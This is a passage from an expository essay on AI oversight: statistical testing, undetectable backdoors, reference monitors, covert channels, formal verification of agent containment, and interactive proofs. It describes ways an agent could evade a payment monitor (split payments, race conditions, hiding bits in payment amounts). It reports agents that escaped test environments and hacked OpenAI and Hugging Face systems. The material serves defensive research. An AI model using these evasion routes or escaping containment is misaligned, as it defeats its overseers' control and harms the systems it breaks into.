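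About 3,000 clean runs exclude a rate of one in a thousand, and about three million exclude one in a million. But no number of clean runs can show that the rate is zero, because after $n$ of them the agent could still have a rate of $1/(100n)$, at which it would pass the test at least 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose the company wants at most a 1 per cent chance of theft over ten years, during which the agent will handle 73,000 requests. The chance of theft per request must then be below about one in 7.3 million, which takes about 22 million runs without a theft to establish. The result is valid only if the test requests resemble the real ones and the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that waits until step $H+1$ to steal also passes, so the overseer would have to repeat the test before each new stretch of work.

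Even a cleverer method probably can't efficiently establish that an agent's probability of stealing is exactly zero, because such a method would also solve 3-SAT. Given any list of 3-SAT conditions, we can build an agent that picks a random assignment of the variables and steals if the assignment satisfies every condition. The agent finishes quickly, and its probability of stealing is zero exactly when the conditions have no solution. An efficient test for zero would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, and for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The 3-SAT algorithms known as of October 2026 are far from efficient.

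Yao (2025) reaches a matching result in *The Alignment Trap*: checking that an agent's policy gives no harmful output on any input is coNP-complete, and so as hard as showing that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. Yao also makes the much stronger claim that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible, which doesn't follow from the hardness result, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for a system designed to be checked.

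### Flaws that efficient inspection can't find

An overseer can't rely on inspecting a model's internals to find rare flaws that tests miss. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection finds. For some training methods, this holds even if the inspector sees all the weights and training data. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) proves, also under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient filter on a model's prompts or outputs can be relied on to stop all harmful content.

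Unlike the halting argument, these results apply only to overseers with limited computing power, and they depend on the kind of conjecture that AI systems began to test in 2026. They also concern flaws that somebody designed to be hard to find, and don't show that ordinary training produces such flaws. An overseer may not always need to find a flaw to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, published by Goldwasser and three colleagues in 2025, deals with removing backdoors without detecting them.

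### Deciding and enforcing

An overseer doesn't have to decide the question for every agent. It can reject any agent it can't prove safe, or let agents run and block the bad event when one attempts it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares the two approaches.

A checker that must accept or reject every program before it runs can enforce an undecidable policy only by also rejecting some programs that comply. Suppose the policy is that programs must eventually finish. The checker could simulate each program for 100 steps and accept only those that finish in that time. It would never accept a program that runs forever, but it would reject every program that needs 101 steps to finish.

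A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts an unsafe agent, must fail to accept some safe agents. Suppose one eventually accepted every safe agent. The overseer could then run it alongside a search for violations. The checker would eventually accept any safe agent, and the search would eventually find a violation by any unsafe one, so together they would decide EVERBAD, which is undecidable. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds a related limit for individual decisions, where any fixed sound verifier fails to certify some cases that comply with the policy once the shortest possible description of a case is long enough.

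How many useful systems an overseer must reject for lack of proof depends on what it tries to prove. Programmers can write a payment gate so that it is easy to verify. Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will do on every input, so a company that insisted on such a proof would probably have to reject every useful model.

An overseer that can block a forbidden action doesn't need to prove that the agent will never attempt it. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program must never write to the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. No checker can decide for every program whether it will obey, but a monitor can enforce the policy by watching the program run and stopping it just before a forbidden write.

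The same goes for the agent $A_P$. Even if nobody ever learns whether $P$ finishes, the payment gate will refuse the request for £1 million if it arrives. Melo and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI models that always finish their computation, in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that overseers can't escape undecidability by having one AI supervise another. Any supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be general, so it would need a supervisor too, and so on without end. He also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent will remain safe after it next modifies itself. Both arguments apply to a supervisor that has to predict what the agent will do. The gate only compares a number with a cap, and its proof doesn't rely on the agent's code, so the proof still holds after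 the agent rewrites itself.

The gate does have to detect the bad event from the information available at the time. A request for £1 million is easy to detect, but harm to people often isn't. A £400 payment to an approved supplier might lead to an injury months later, and a gate that had to prevent this would need to predict the consequences of each payment. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that problem undecidable in general.

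## What can be enforced whatever the agent does?

The payment gate is a small reference monitor, a component that checks every request a program makes before anything happens. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended reference monitors for the job. The threat was a malicious user who could write and run any program on the machine, which is close to the position of an AI agent that writes code. Anderson set three requirements:

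- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Honeywell's operating system GCOS III failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson didn't think test attacks could replace such analysis.

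A payment gate could be short enough to meet these requirements. But even a perfect monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rule.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor has only the steps so far to go on. It can't examine the program's code, its future steps or what it would have done in other circumstances. Write $\hat P(\sigma)$ for "the run $\sigma$ is acceptable". Schneider derived three conditions that any enforceable policy must meet:

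1. The policy judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If a finite run $\tau$ is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it: $\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma : \neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)$. The program might stop right after $\tau$, so the monitor can't let $\tau$ pass in the hope that later steps will put things right.
3. If a run is unacceptable, some finite beginning of it already is: $\neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i : \neg\hat P(\sigma_i)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ steps.

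Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The daily cap meets all three because the day's payments are enough to tell whether the company has exceeded it, no later payment can undo a breach, and every breach happens at a particular payment. The gate refuses that payment instead of halting the agent, a difference Schneider considers immaterial.

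A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties, including deadlines such as "pay every valid invoice within an hour", because it can't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can prevent every violation by blocking an action. For example, it can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failure" by blocking logins, but it has no action to block when the hour passes and an invoice is still unpaid.

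A designer can use the condition to decide which parts of a policy to give to the gate. The gate can enforce "no payments for three hours after the director reports fraud". Enforcing "pay within three hours" requires a component that can make payments itself and a bank that carries them out on time. Basin and colleagues also show that a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable if a finite-state machine can describe the rule. For some more expressive rule languages, no program can decide this in every case.

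### Leaks and lies

"Leak nothing" fails Schneider's requirement that a policy can be evaluated on each run separately. Suppose the agent has seen a sealed bid, which is either high or low, and then pays Jones either £400 or £401. If all four combinations are equally likely, Jones learns nothing about the bid from the amount. If a monitor then blocks the low bid with £401 and the high bid with £400, Jones can infer the bid from the amount, even though the two remaining runs were harmless before. Whether a run leaks depends on which other runs are possible, and a monitor sees only one run. Blocking more behaviour can therefore create a leak, although it can never break a safety property.

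An overseer can enforce a stricter rule instead. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send any message after it has read a file, but this also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

The drawback is severe for language models, because anything a model reads may influence anything it later writes. Information-flow control attaches a label such as "confidential" to data and tracks that label through a program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, explains that when a model combines several sources, the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries all their labels. Soon every output carries every label, and the labels no longer help decide what the agent may send.

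"Be truthful" is unenforceable for another reason. It has the form of a safety property, because a false statement happens at a definite moment and no later honesty undoes it, but a monitor that receives the words "this invoice is genuine" has no access to the facts that would make them true or false. If the warehouse keeps a reliable record of deliveries, the gate can check it and enforce "no payment without a matching delivery". That rule protects the company from some lies but doesn't make the agent honest.

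### How much can leak through permitted payments?

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program on confidential data so that it can't pass the data to anyone except its caller. He distinguished three routes for a leak. Storage includes any file that someone else can read later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its work. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as how busy the program makes the computer.

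A program that never calls another program can't leak information, but Lampson considered forbidding such calls impractical. He instead proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Where masking requires too many resources, the caller can limit how much information a channel carries.

The payments the gate allows can carry a message to an approved supplier that secretly cooperates with the agent. The agent may make any series of whole-pound payments totalling at most £10,000 a day. The running totals after each payment form a set of whole numbers from 1 to 10,000, and each such set corresponds to exactly one series of payments. There are therefore $2^{10000}$ possible series, so the supplier can receive 10,000 bits a day from the amounts alone, enough for roughly 200 words of text.

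A limit of 20 payments a day reduces this to

$$\log_2 \sum_{k=0}^{20} \binom{10000}{k} \approx 205 \text{ bits},$$

which is still enough for three 16-digit card numbers. Masking reduces it further. Lampson compares masking to the use of purchase orders, in which the customer works out the bill in advance. If staff enter the payee and amount of 20 orders each morning, and the gate pays the ones the agent has approved in a fixed order at 5 pm, the agent has only 20 yes-or-no choices and can send at most 20 bits. To reach zero, the gate would have to ignore the agent.

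These limits hold for an agent of any capability because they depend on the number of possible messages, not on how the agent chooses among them. Each limit also comes from a rule that a monitor can enforce, so an overseer who can't enforce "leak nothing" exactly can still enforce a numerical limit on a known channel. Finding all the channels is harder, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to do so in a system of even moderate complexity.

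### A machine-checked proof for the gate

A monitor's code may fail to follow its policy. Moon and Varshney address this with containment verification, which proves that the software between an AI and the world obeys a policy for every action the AI could choose. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program represents the AI as a method with no body, so the checker must check the policy for every value of the declared action type, and it accepts the program only if the policy holds for all of them.

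The proof compares an abstract machine, which is a short description of safe behaviour, with a more detailed model of the real code. A relation specifies which states of the two machines correspond. There are three things to prove about it:

- The starting states correspond.
- Whenever the code takes a step on some action, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a corresponding state.
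- If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the code's step obeys the concrete policy.

The abstract machine must also obey its policy whatever actions it receives. Then, for any run of the code with actions from any agent, we can start from the corresponding initial states and match each step of the code with a step of the abstract machine. Every abstract step obeys the policy, so every step of the code does too.

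For the payment gate, leave midnight aside and let the abstract machine store only the total $S$. It pays $a$ pounds and adds $a$ to $S$ if $S + a \le 10{,}000$, and otherwise refuses. Suppose the real gate stores no total but keeps a ledger of payments $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and adds them up when a request arrives. The two states correspond when

$$S = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_k .$$

At the start, the ledger is empty and $S$ is zero. A payment adds the same amount to both, and a refusal changes neither. The real gate therefore makes only payments that the abstract one would make, and the cap holds.

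The same proof attempt would expose a plausible bug. Suppose the programmer adds a payment to the ledger only when the bank confirms it. After a first payment of £10,000, the abstract total is 10,000 but the ledger is still empty, so the states no longer correspond and Dafny rejects the proof. The agent could exploit this bug by requesting another £10,000 before the confirmation arrives.

### What Moon and Varshney verified

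Their test case was PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that passes a model's chosen actions on to tools. The interface they verified has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, which fill six Dafny modules. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two example workflows. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a workflow. This is little effort by the standards of formal verification, but the target was tiny. Nobody yet knows how well the method works on frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

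One result shows how a correct proof can be worthless. The second workflow reads documents from an approved list, but its policy template had fields only for files and tool calls. When the Claude models could see the workflow's code, they left the record of tool calls empty, so "Every tool call is on the approved list" was true only because there were no tool calls to check. Dafny and three automatic tests for bad specifications accepted the proof, although it established nothing about which documents the agent could read. When the models had to write the policy without seeing the code, they used the tool-call fields to represent documents, and the proof did restrict which documents the agent could read.

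The payment gate could have the same problem. A proof that every payment in the ledger respects the cap is useless if the code records its payments somewhere else.

Besides the policy itself, the trusted base for a deployed system of this kind contains four things. The first is the claim that every effect passes through the interface. A tool that runs arbitrary commands makes this claim nearly useless, because the proof then guarantees only that the agent used an approved tool. The second is the set of links between the model and the real system, including the parser that turns the AI's text into typed actions and the definitions of which states and events correspond. The third is the proof tools. Dafny has to check the proof correctly, and its compiler has to produce code that behaves as the proof describes. The fourth is the operating system, the Python runtime and the hardware. The formal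 model leaves out timing, hardware faults and concurrent operations, so it would miss the flaw that lets two simultaneous requests for £10,000 both pass.

### Checking each action with a solver

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach but check each action as it arrives. (They are a different group from the one that tested single-use permits.) Their system uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The system blocks a requested action if the solver finds that the action, the current state and a fixed list of rules contradict each other.

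One of their tests closely resembles the payment gate. The total paid is $o$, the daily limit is $\ell = 500$, and the agent has privilege level $p = 1$. The rules are

$$o \le \ell, \qquad \ell \ne 500 \Rightarrow p \ge 10 .$$

The agents tried to split a large payment into small ones or to change the limit. Across five language models, the solver made the right decision every time and took 0.44 milliseconds on average. An AI judge took about 15 seconds, and its accuracy ranged from 43 to 100 per cent depending on the model. A conventional access-control system was right half the time for four of the five models.

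The conventional system examined each request separately, so the test mainly shows that a monitor must keep track of earlier requests. An ordinary gate that compared the running total of payments with the cap would also have stopped the split payments. A solver becomes more useful when many rules interact.

Anyone who extends the method should be careful about what the solver is asked to find. In this design, it approves an action if some outcome satisfies the rules. That is harmless in the paper's model, where each request completely determines the next state. Now suppose the company has paid £9,700 and the agent requests £300, but the bank may add an unknown fee $f \ge 0$ that counts towards the cap. The condition

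$$9{,}700 + 300 + f \le 10{,}000$$

can be true, with $f = 0$, so the solver approves the payment. If the bank then charges £15, the company exceeds its cap. The safe method is to search for an outcome that breaks a rule, and to refuse the action if there is one.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only violations of the listed rules, so an agent can follow every listed rule and still exploit a missing one. They recommend the method for a few non-negotiable limits rather than broad commercial policies.

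*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also treats the AI model as untrusted and calls for a separate component to authorise its actions, but it focuses more on how hard the rules are to write. "Do not share sensitive data" has no fixed formal meaning, and what an agent needs to do changes from task to task. If a language model translated such instructions into formal rules, that model would become part of the trusted base. The paper examines eleven real attacks on AI products and finds that information-flow security failed in every one. In one case, the coding tool Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its list of exceptions included another such command, so a proof that the tool followed its list would not have prevented the attack.

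### Refusing early enough

The payment gate can act at the last moment, because refusing a payment always prevents a breach. Physical systems may require earlier intervention. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The paper's solution is a shield, a monitor that blocks any action after which a bad state might become unavoidable.

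To build a shield, they treat safety as a game between the controller and its environment. At each turn the environment produces an observation $l$, and the controller responds with an action $a$, which leads from state $g$ to state $\delta(g,l,a)$. Let $W_0$ be the set of states that are not themselves bad. Then repeatedly remove any state from which the environment can force the controller out of the set:

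$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \forall l \;\exists a :\; \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i \,\}.$$

The number of states is finite, so this process stops at some set $W$. From any state in $W$, the controller can avoid the bad states forever. The shield allows exactly the actions that lead to a state in $W$. If the agent chooses another action, the shield can substitute a safe one, which is useful when doing nothing is dangerous. The agent can use any learning method, or none, without affecting the guarantee.

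Their main example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. In the worst case, an open valve adds 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks it from opening when the tank contains more than 93. A closed valve can let the level fall by 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. The game has 602 states.

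The shield doesn't need an exact model of the tank, but the real tank must stay within the limits the model allows. If the valve can let in 2.5 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 100.5. The correctness proof doesn't cover this, because any departure from the model counts as a win for the controller in the game. An agent that can change the environment in a way the model omits, for example by opening a second valve, can therefore defeat the shield without choosing a forbidden action.

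Supervisory control, a branch of control theory that Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s, deals with the same problem. A supervisor can disable some events but not others. Let $L$ be the set of runs that can physically happen and $K$ the set of runs that the supervisor permits. If $u$ is an event it can't disable, then

$$s \in K \;\text{ and }\; su \in L \;\Rightarrow\; su \in K .$$

The supervisor has to prevent the run $s$ if an event that it can't prevent would cause harm after $s$. Basin and colleagues place the same condition on actions that a monitor can only observe.

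If the agent could also sign up for subscriptions, the payment gate would need to reserve money for them in advance. Suppose a supplier may collect up to £500 a day directly from the company's bank account. The gate can't refuse that charge when it arrives, so it has to set aside £500 every midnight and allow only £9,500 of other payments. If the contract lets the supplier raise its price, the £500 in the model is wrong and the cap can fail. A capable agent that wanted to exceed the cap would look for contracts like that.

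### Escapes from test environments

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Now that proofs are easier to produce, it is practical to verify more of the trusted base, but a proof about a library doesn't show that an agent can't bypass it.

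*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses one of the OpenAI incidents. OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct network connections and turned off some of the models' own safeguards for internal tests. The agents could still make internet requests through a shared service for fetching software packages. With no outside attacker directing them, they used the service to communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate, then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

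In the terms of containment verification, the overseers' claim that every effect passed through the interface was false. The position paper concludes that the incident doesn't show containment to be inherently ineffective, because the test environment violated established principles, including that a monitor must check every request. This reading is fair but too easy to apply after the fact, because almost any escape will turn out to involve some such violation, and overseers need to be able to find it before the agent does.

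That is the purpose of Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely. The paper notes that containment is especially hard to validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services. A payment agent needs to make only one kind of request, so its gate can be small, but an agent that writes software needs compilers, packages and network access. Each service the agent can reach must be simple enough to analyse or sit behind a monitor that is. That monitor must control both what the agent does directly and what the service does for it.

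## Can a weak checker trust answers from an agent with unlimited computing power?

A payment gate can compare a number with a cap, but it can't tell whether an agent has answered a hard question truthfully. Suppose 200 suppliers have each made the company an offer with conditions, such as "Jones's discount applies only if you also buy from Smith". The agent reports that no combination of offers meets all the conditions, so the company will have to pay more elsewhere. If the agent had found a suitable combination, anyone could check it quickly. But nobody knows a general way to give equally short evidence that none exists, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

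An interactive proof gets round this by letting the checker ask questions. The prover, in this case the agent, makes a claim and may have unlimited computing power. The checker is a fast program that uses random numbers the prover can't predict. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. For soundness, lecture notes from Georgetown University require that, for every false claim and every prover strategy $P$,

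$$\Pr[\text{the checker accepts after questioning } P] \le \tfrac{1}{3} .$$

The one-third limit on error is only a convention. If the checker repeats the whole conversation 40 times with new random numbers, the probability that a false claim passes every time is below one in $10^{19}$, however capable the agent is.

The random numbers are essential. Without them, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. The checker could then read that as an ordinary proof, so asking questions would add nothing.

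### Catching a false total

The sum-check protocol lets a prover establish the total of a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) illustrates it with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ and arithmetic modulo 7, so that 8 counts as 1. The four combinations give 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the true total is 4. Suppose the agent claims that it is 5:

1. The checker asks for the total as a formula in $x_1$, with $x_2$ already summed over 0 and 1. The true formula is $2x_1 + 1$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie. The agent sends $3x_1 + 1$ instead, whose values add up to 5.
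2. The checker draws a random number from 0 to 6, say 5. The agent's formula gives 16 there, which counts as 2. The agent is now committed to the claim that $f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 2$, when the true value is 4.
3. The checker asks for $f(5, x_2)$ as a formula. The truth is $x_2 + 5$, but the agent has to lie again, and sends $2x_2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2.
4. The checker draws another number, say 3. The agent's formula gives 6. The checker works out for itself that $f(5,3) = 8$, which counts as 1, and rejects the claim.

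Each lie forces another one, until the agent has to lie about a single value that the checker can compute. The agent escapes only if a random number happens to fall where the false formula and the true one agree. The formulas in the first round agree only at 0, and those in the second only at 5. The agent's chance is therefore

$$\frac17 + \frac67\cdot\frac17 = \frac{13}{49} \approx 27\% ,$$

and more computing power can't raise it, because two different straight lines meet at most once.

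In general, let the polynomial have $n$ variables and degree at most $d$ in each, and let $F$ be the field, the set of numbers from which the checker draws. Two different formulas of degree $d$ agree in at most $d$ places, so each round gives a liar a chance of at most $d/|F|$. Over $n$ rounds,

$$\Pr[\text{a false total passes}] \le \frac{nd}{|F|} .$$

The bound assumes that the agent sends each formula before it learns that round's random number. If the agent knew in advance that the first random number would be 5, it could send $5x_1$ in step 1. This formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total of 5, but its value at 5 is the true one, 4. The agent could then answer honestly in every later step, and the checker would accept the false total. The checker must therefore keep each number secret until the agent has sent its formula, and the checker's random number generator is part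 of the trusted base.

In MIT's version of the example, the claimed total is correct and the prover sends a false formula only in the second round. The final check catches that too. So even an agent with a true claim has almost no freedom in what it sends, which makes it hard to hide messages in the conversation the way an agent can hide them in permitted payments.

### From two variables to twenty

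To apply sum-check to the suppliers' offers, the checker has to turn logic into arithmetic. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* uses 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not $x$" becomes $1-x$, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $x+y-xy$. Multiplying the formulas for all the conditions gives a polynomial $g$ that equals 1 if a combination of offers meets every condition and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's report becomes the claim that $g$ adds up to zero over all combinations.

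If no offer appears in more than three conditions, $g$ has degree at most 3 in each variable. With 20 offers and a field of about $2^{61}$ numbers, the agent can get a false claim accepted with probability at most

$$\frac{20 \times 3}{2^{61}} \approx 2.6\times 10^{-17} ,$$

or about 3 in $10^{17}$, whatever it computes.

The agent sends about 80 numbers, and the checker evaluates $g$ once. Adding up the total directly would take about a million evaluations, which a laptop could manage. With 200 offers, a direct count would take $2^{200}$ evaluations, while the agent would send only about 800 numbers. The field would need more than $2^{200}$ numbers, because otherwise a large count could wrap round to zero. A larger field also makes the error smaller.

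### What an unlimited prover can establish

Shamir found exactly which problems have interactive proofs. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a fast checker of every true claim but not of false ones, except with small probability. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, however long the program takes. Shamir's theorem is

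$$\text{IP} = \text{PSPACE} .$$

This covers much of what an overseer might want to know. For example, a machine with one kilobyte of memory may run for $2^{8192}$ steps, which is far too long to run it and see whether it ever requests £1 million. But the question is in PSPACE, so a prover with unlimited computing power could convince an ordinary computer of the answer, whether it is yes or no. The same is true of Yao's problem of checking a policy for harmful outputs, which is also in PSPACE.

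The theorem also implies that a single prover, however powerful, can't settle the halting problem for a fast checker, because the problem is outside PSPACE.

A more practical difficulty is that an honest agent has to be able to produce the proof. According to MIT, proving a computation that uses $S$ bits of memory takes at least $2^{S \log S}$ steps with Shamir's method. For the one-kilobyte machine, this is about $2^{106{,}000}$ steps, far more than running the machine to the end would take. The protocol would still be sound but useless, because an honest agent couldn't produce the proof and the checker would reject its true claims along with a liar's false ones.

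### Proofs that an honest agent can afford

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum removed much of this burden in 2008 with a doubly efficient interactive proof. The honest prover needs only polynomially more time than the computation takes, and the checker needs far less. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto explain that the checker has to be so much faster because, with as much time as the prover, it could do the computation itself.

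Their protocol treats the computation as layers of simple operations, where each layer uses the results of the one below. The agent starts with a claim about the top layer. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer below, then to one about the next layer down, until the claim concerns only the input, which the checker can read. For an input of length $n$ and a computation with $S$ operations in $D$ layers, the costs are

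$$\text{checker: } O(n) + D\cdot\text{polylog}(S), \qquad \text{honest prover: } \text{poly}(S) ,$$

where polylog$(S)$ is a fixed power of the logarithm of $S$. The operations also have to follow a regular pattern, so that the checker doesn't need to read a full list of them.

Suppose the company wants to know whether any three of its 10,000 invoices add up to a suspicious total. There are about 167 billion sets of three. A computer can examine each set independently, so the computation is very wide but has few layers, and the protocol saves the checker a lot of work. The protocol saves much less work on a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before it.

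The limit on the prover's time applies only to completeness. The soundness bound stays the same however much computation a hostile agent uses.

These protocols also require exact arithmetic, whereas neural networks usually round their numbers. An overseer that wanted proof of what a network had computed would therefore mistake harmless rounding for a lie. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, generalises sum-check to totals that are only approximately correct. The checker allows a small error $\delta$ in each round, so small lies can get through, but the chance that a false total passes shrinks as its error grows relative to $\delta$.

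### When a "proof" assumes a limited prover

In this field, an argument is a protocol like an interactive proof, except that its soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. People often call both proofs, so the difference is easy to miss.

Arguments are popular because they can do things that proofs can't. Suppose the agent has a gigabyte of evidence for a claim. In an argument, it can send a short fingerprint of the evidence, computed with a hash function, and then reveal only the few parts that the checker picks at random. The exchange can be much shorter than the evidence. ZKProof (2020), in an explanation of sum-check, reports strong evidence that interactive proofs can't be this short in general.

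The fingerprint is also the weak point because it is shorter than the evidence, so many different files must share the same fingerprint. An agent with unlimited computing power could find a collection of such files and reveal parts of whichever one suited the checker's questions. The guarantee therefore depends on assuming that the agent's computing power is limited. AI systems challenged assumptions of this kind in 2026.

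An overseer buying a system with "cryptographic proofs" should ask whether they are proofs in the strict sense or arguments, which are only guaranteed to protect against false claims from agents with limited computing power. The short non-interactive ones, called SNARKs, are arguments.

### Computations that consult people

Many questions an overseer cares about depend on human judgement. Suppose the agent drafts a contract with 10,000 passages and claims that a lawyer would find them fair. The theory treats the lawyer as an oracle whose workings nobody can write down. Sum-check doesn't work here because it needs the value of a polynomial at random points. A lawyer can say whether a passage is fair with a certain clause (1) or without it (0), but can't judge a passage in which the clause has the value 5.

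One response is to have two competing AIs argue in front of the checker. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for protocols with one prover instead, because they doubt that a checker can count on having two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no efficient protocol of this kind can cover every computation. For example, suppose a lawyer claims that none of the 10,000 passages in a contract is unfair. If one is unfair, a checker that asks the lawyer about 100 passages at random has only a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

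Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that changing up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers never changes the result, on any input. Suppose the question is whether at least 90 per cent of the passages are fair, and the true share is always above 95 per cent or below 85. Then changing up to 5 per cent of the answers can't change the result, so the computation is 0.05-robust.

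When the computation fixes all its questions in advance, the protocol works like this:

1. The agent runs the computation and records every question and answer. It then gives an interactive proof of proximity, in which the checker reads only a few entries of the record. Such a proof guarantees only that the record is close to one that leads to the claimed result.
2. The agent sends the entries that the checker has chosen, and the checker puts those questions to the lawyer to confirm the answers.
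3. The agent uses the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to prove that the computation really asks those questions.

To see why this is sound, suppose the claimed result is false. By robustness, every record within a share $\varepsilon$ of the true one gives the correct result, so any record that supports the false result is further than $\varepsilon$ from the true one. The proof of proximity is then very likely to fail on entries from the true record, and steps 2 and 3 make it very hard for the agent to supply other entries. This part of the argument holds however much computing power the agent has.

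Checking gets harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the agent could keep several slightly different records and choose between them as the checker asks for entries. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make the agent send a checksum of each level of questions and answers at the start. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, so two different records close to the same original can't have the same checksum. This commits the agent to one record without any cryptographic assumption.

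The paper has four main results. In the table, $d$ is the number of levels of questions, $D$ is the depth of the computation and $n$ is the length of its input. The figures omit logarithmic factors and, for the proofs, the overhead of increasing confidence.

| Computation | Kind of guarantee | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Proof | $1/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
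| Robust, later questions may depend on earlier answers | Proof | $d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, later questions may depend on earlier answers | Argument | $1/\varepsilon$ | Constant |
| Not necessarily robust, but with a low-degree oracle | Argument | 1 | $\log n$ |

In the robust argument, a hash fixes the record, and the checker then tests random entries. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a checker that asks 40 questions has about a 13 per cent chance of missing a record in which more than 5 per cent of the answers are false. With 270 questions, the chance is less than one in a million. These chances are the same whether the full computation requires ten thousand questions to the lawyer or ten million.

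The proofs require more work from the checking program. Its work includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon \ell D$, where $\ell$ is the number of questions in the full computation. For a million questions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\varepsilon\ell$ is 50,000, while $1/\varepsilon$ is only 20. An overseer can choose an $\varepsilon$ smaller than the largest value the computation allows. At 0.001 both figures are 1,000, so the program does a fiftieth of the work and the lawyer answers fifty times as many questions.

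### How much human judgement is robust?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is natural for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer wouldn't mean much. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer could make more tasks robust, but they leave open how to make this precise.

Repetition alone doesn't make the contract check robust. If five lawyers judge each of the 10,000 passages, and the claim is that the majority finds every passage fair, three changed answers about one passage can still reverse the result. Three out of 50,000 answers is a smaller share than one out of 10,000. The extra lawyers protect against scattered errors, but robustness has to hold even when all the changes fall in the worst place, such as the one passage where a hostile agent has hidden a ruinous clause. The method therefore suits claims about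 large shares, with a clear margin, much better than claims that nothing is wrong.

The low-degree result avoids the need for robustness but asks a lot of the oracle. Its answers must follow a polynomial of low degree, and the checker must be able to get the polynomial's value at any point in the field. The agent commits to one polynomial $G$ that encodes its questions and another, $F$, that encodes the answers. The checker picks a random point $u$ and asks the oracle once whether

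$$F(u) = O(G(u)) .$$

If any answer is false, the two sides are different polynomials and almost certainly differ at $u$. The commitments rely on the hardness of a lattice problem, so the protocol is an argument rather than a proof.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the oracle could be a database such as the web, since a standard method extends any table of data to a low-degree polynomial. But with the methods Georgetown University describes, evaluating such a polynomial at a random point takes time proportional to the size of the table. The single question takes the checker little computation only if something trustworthy has the whole database and does that work. Nobody has shown that human judgement has this kind of structure.

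### Models that prove their own answers

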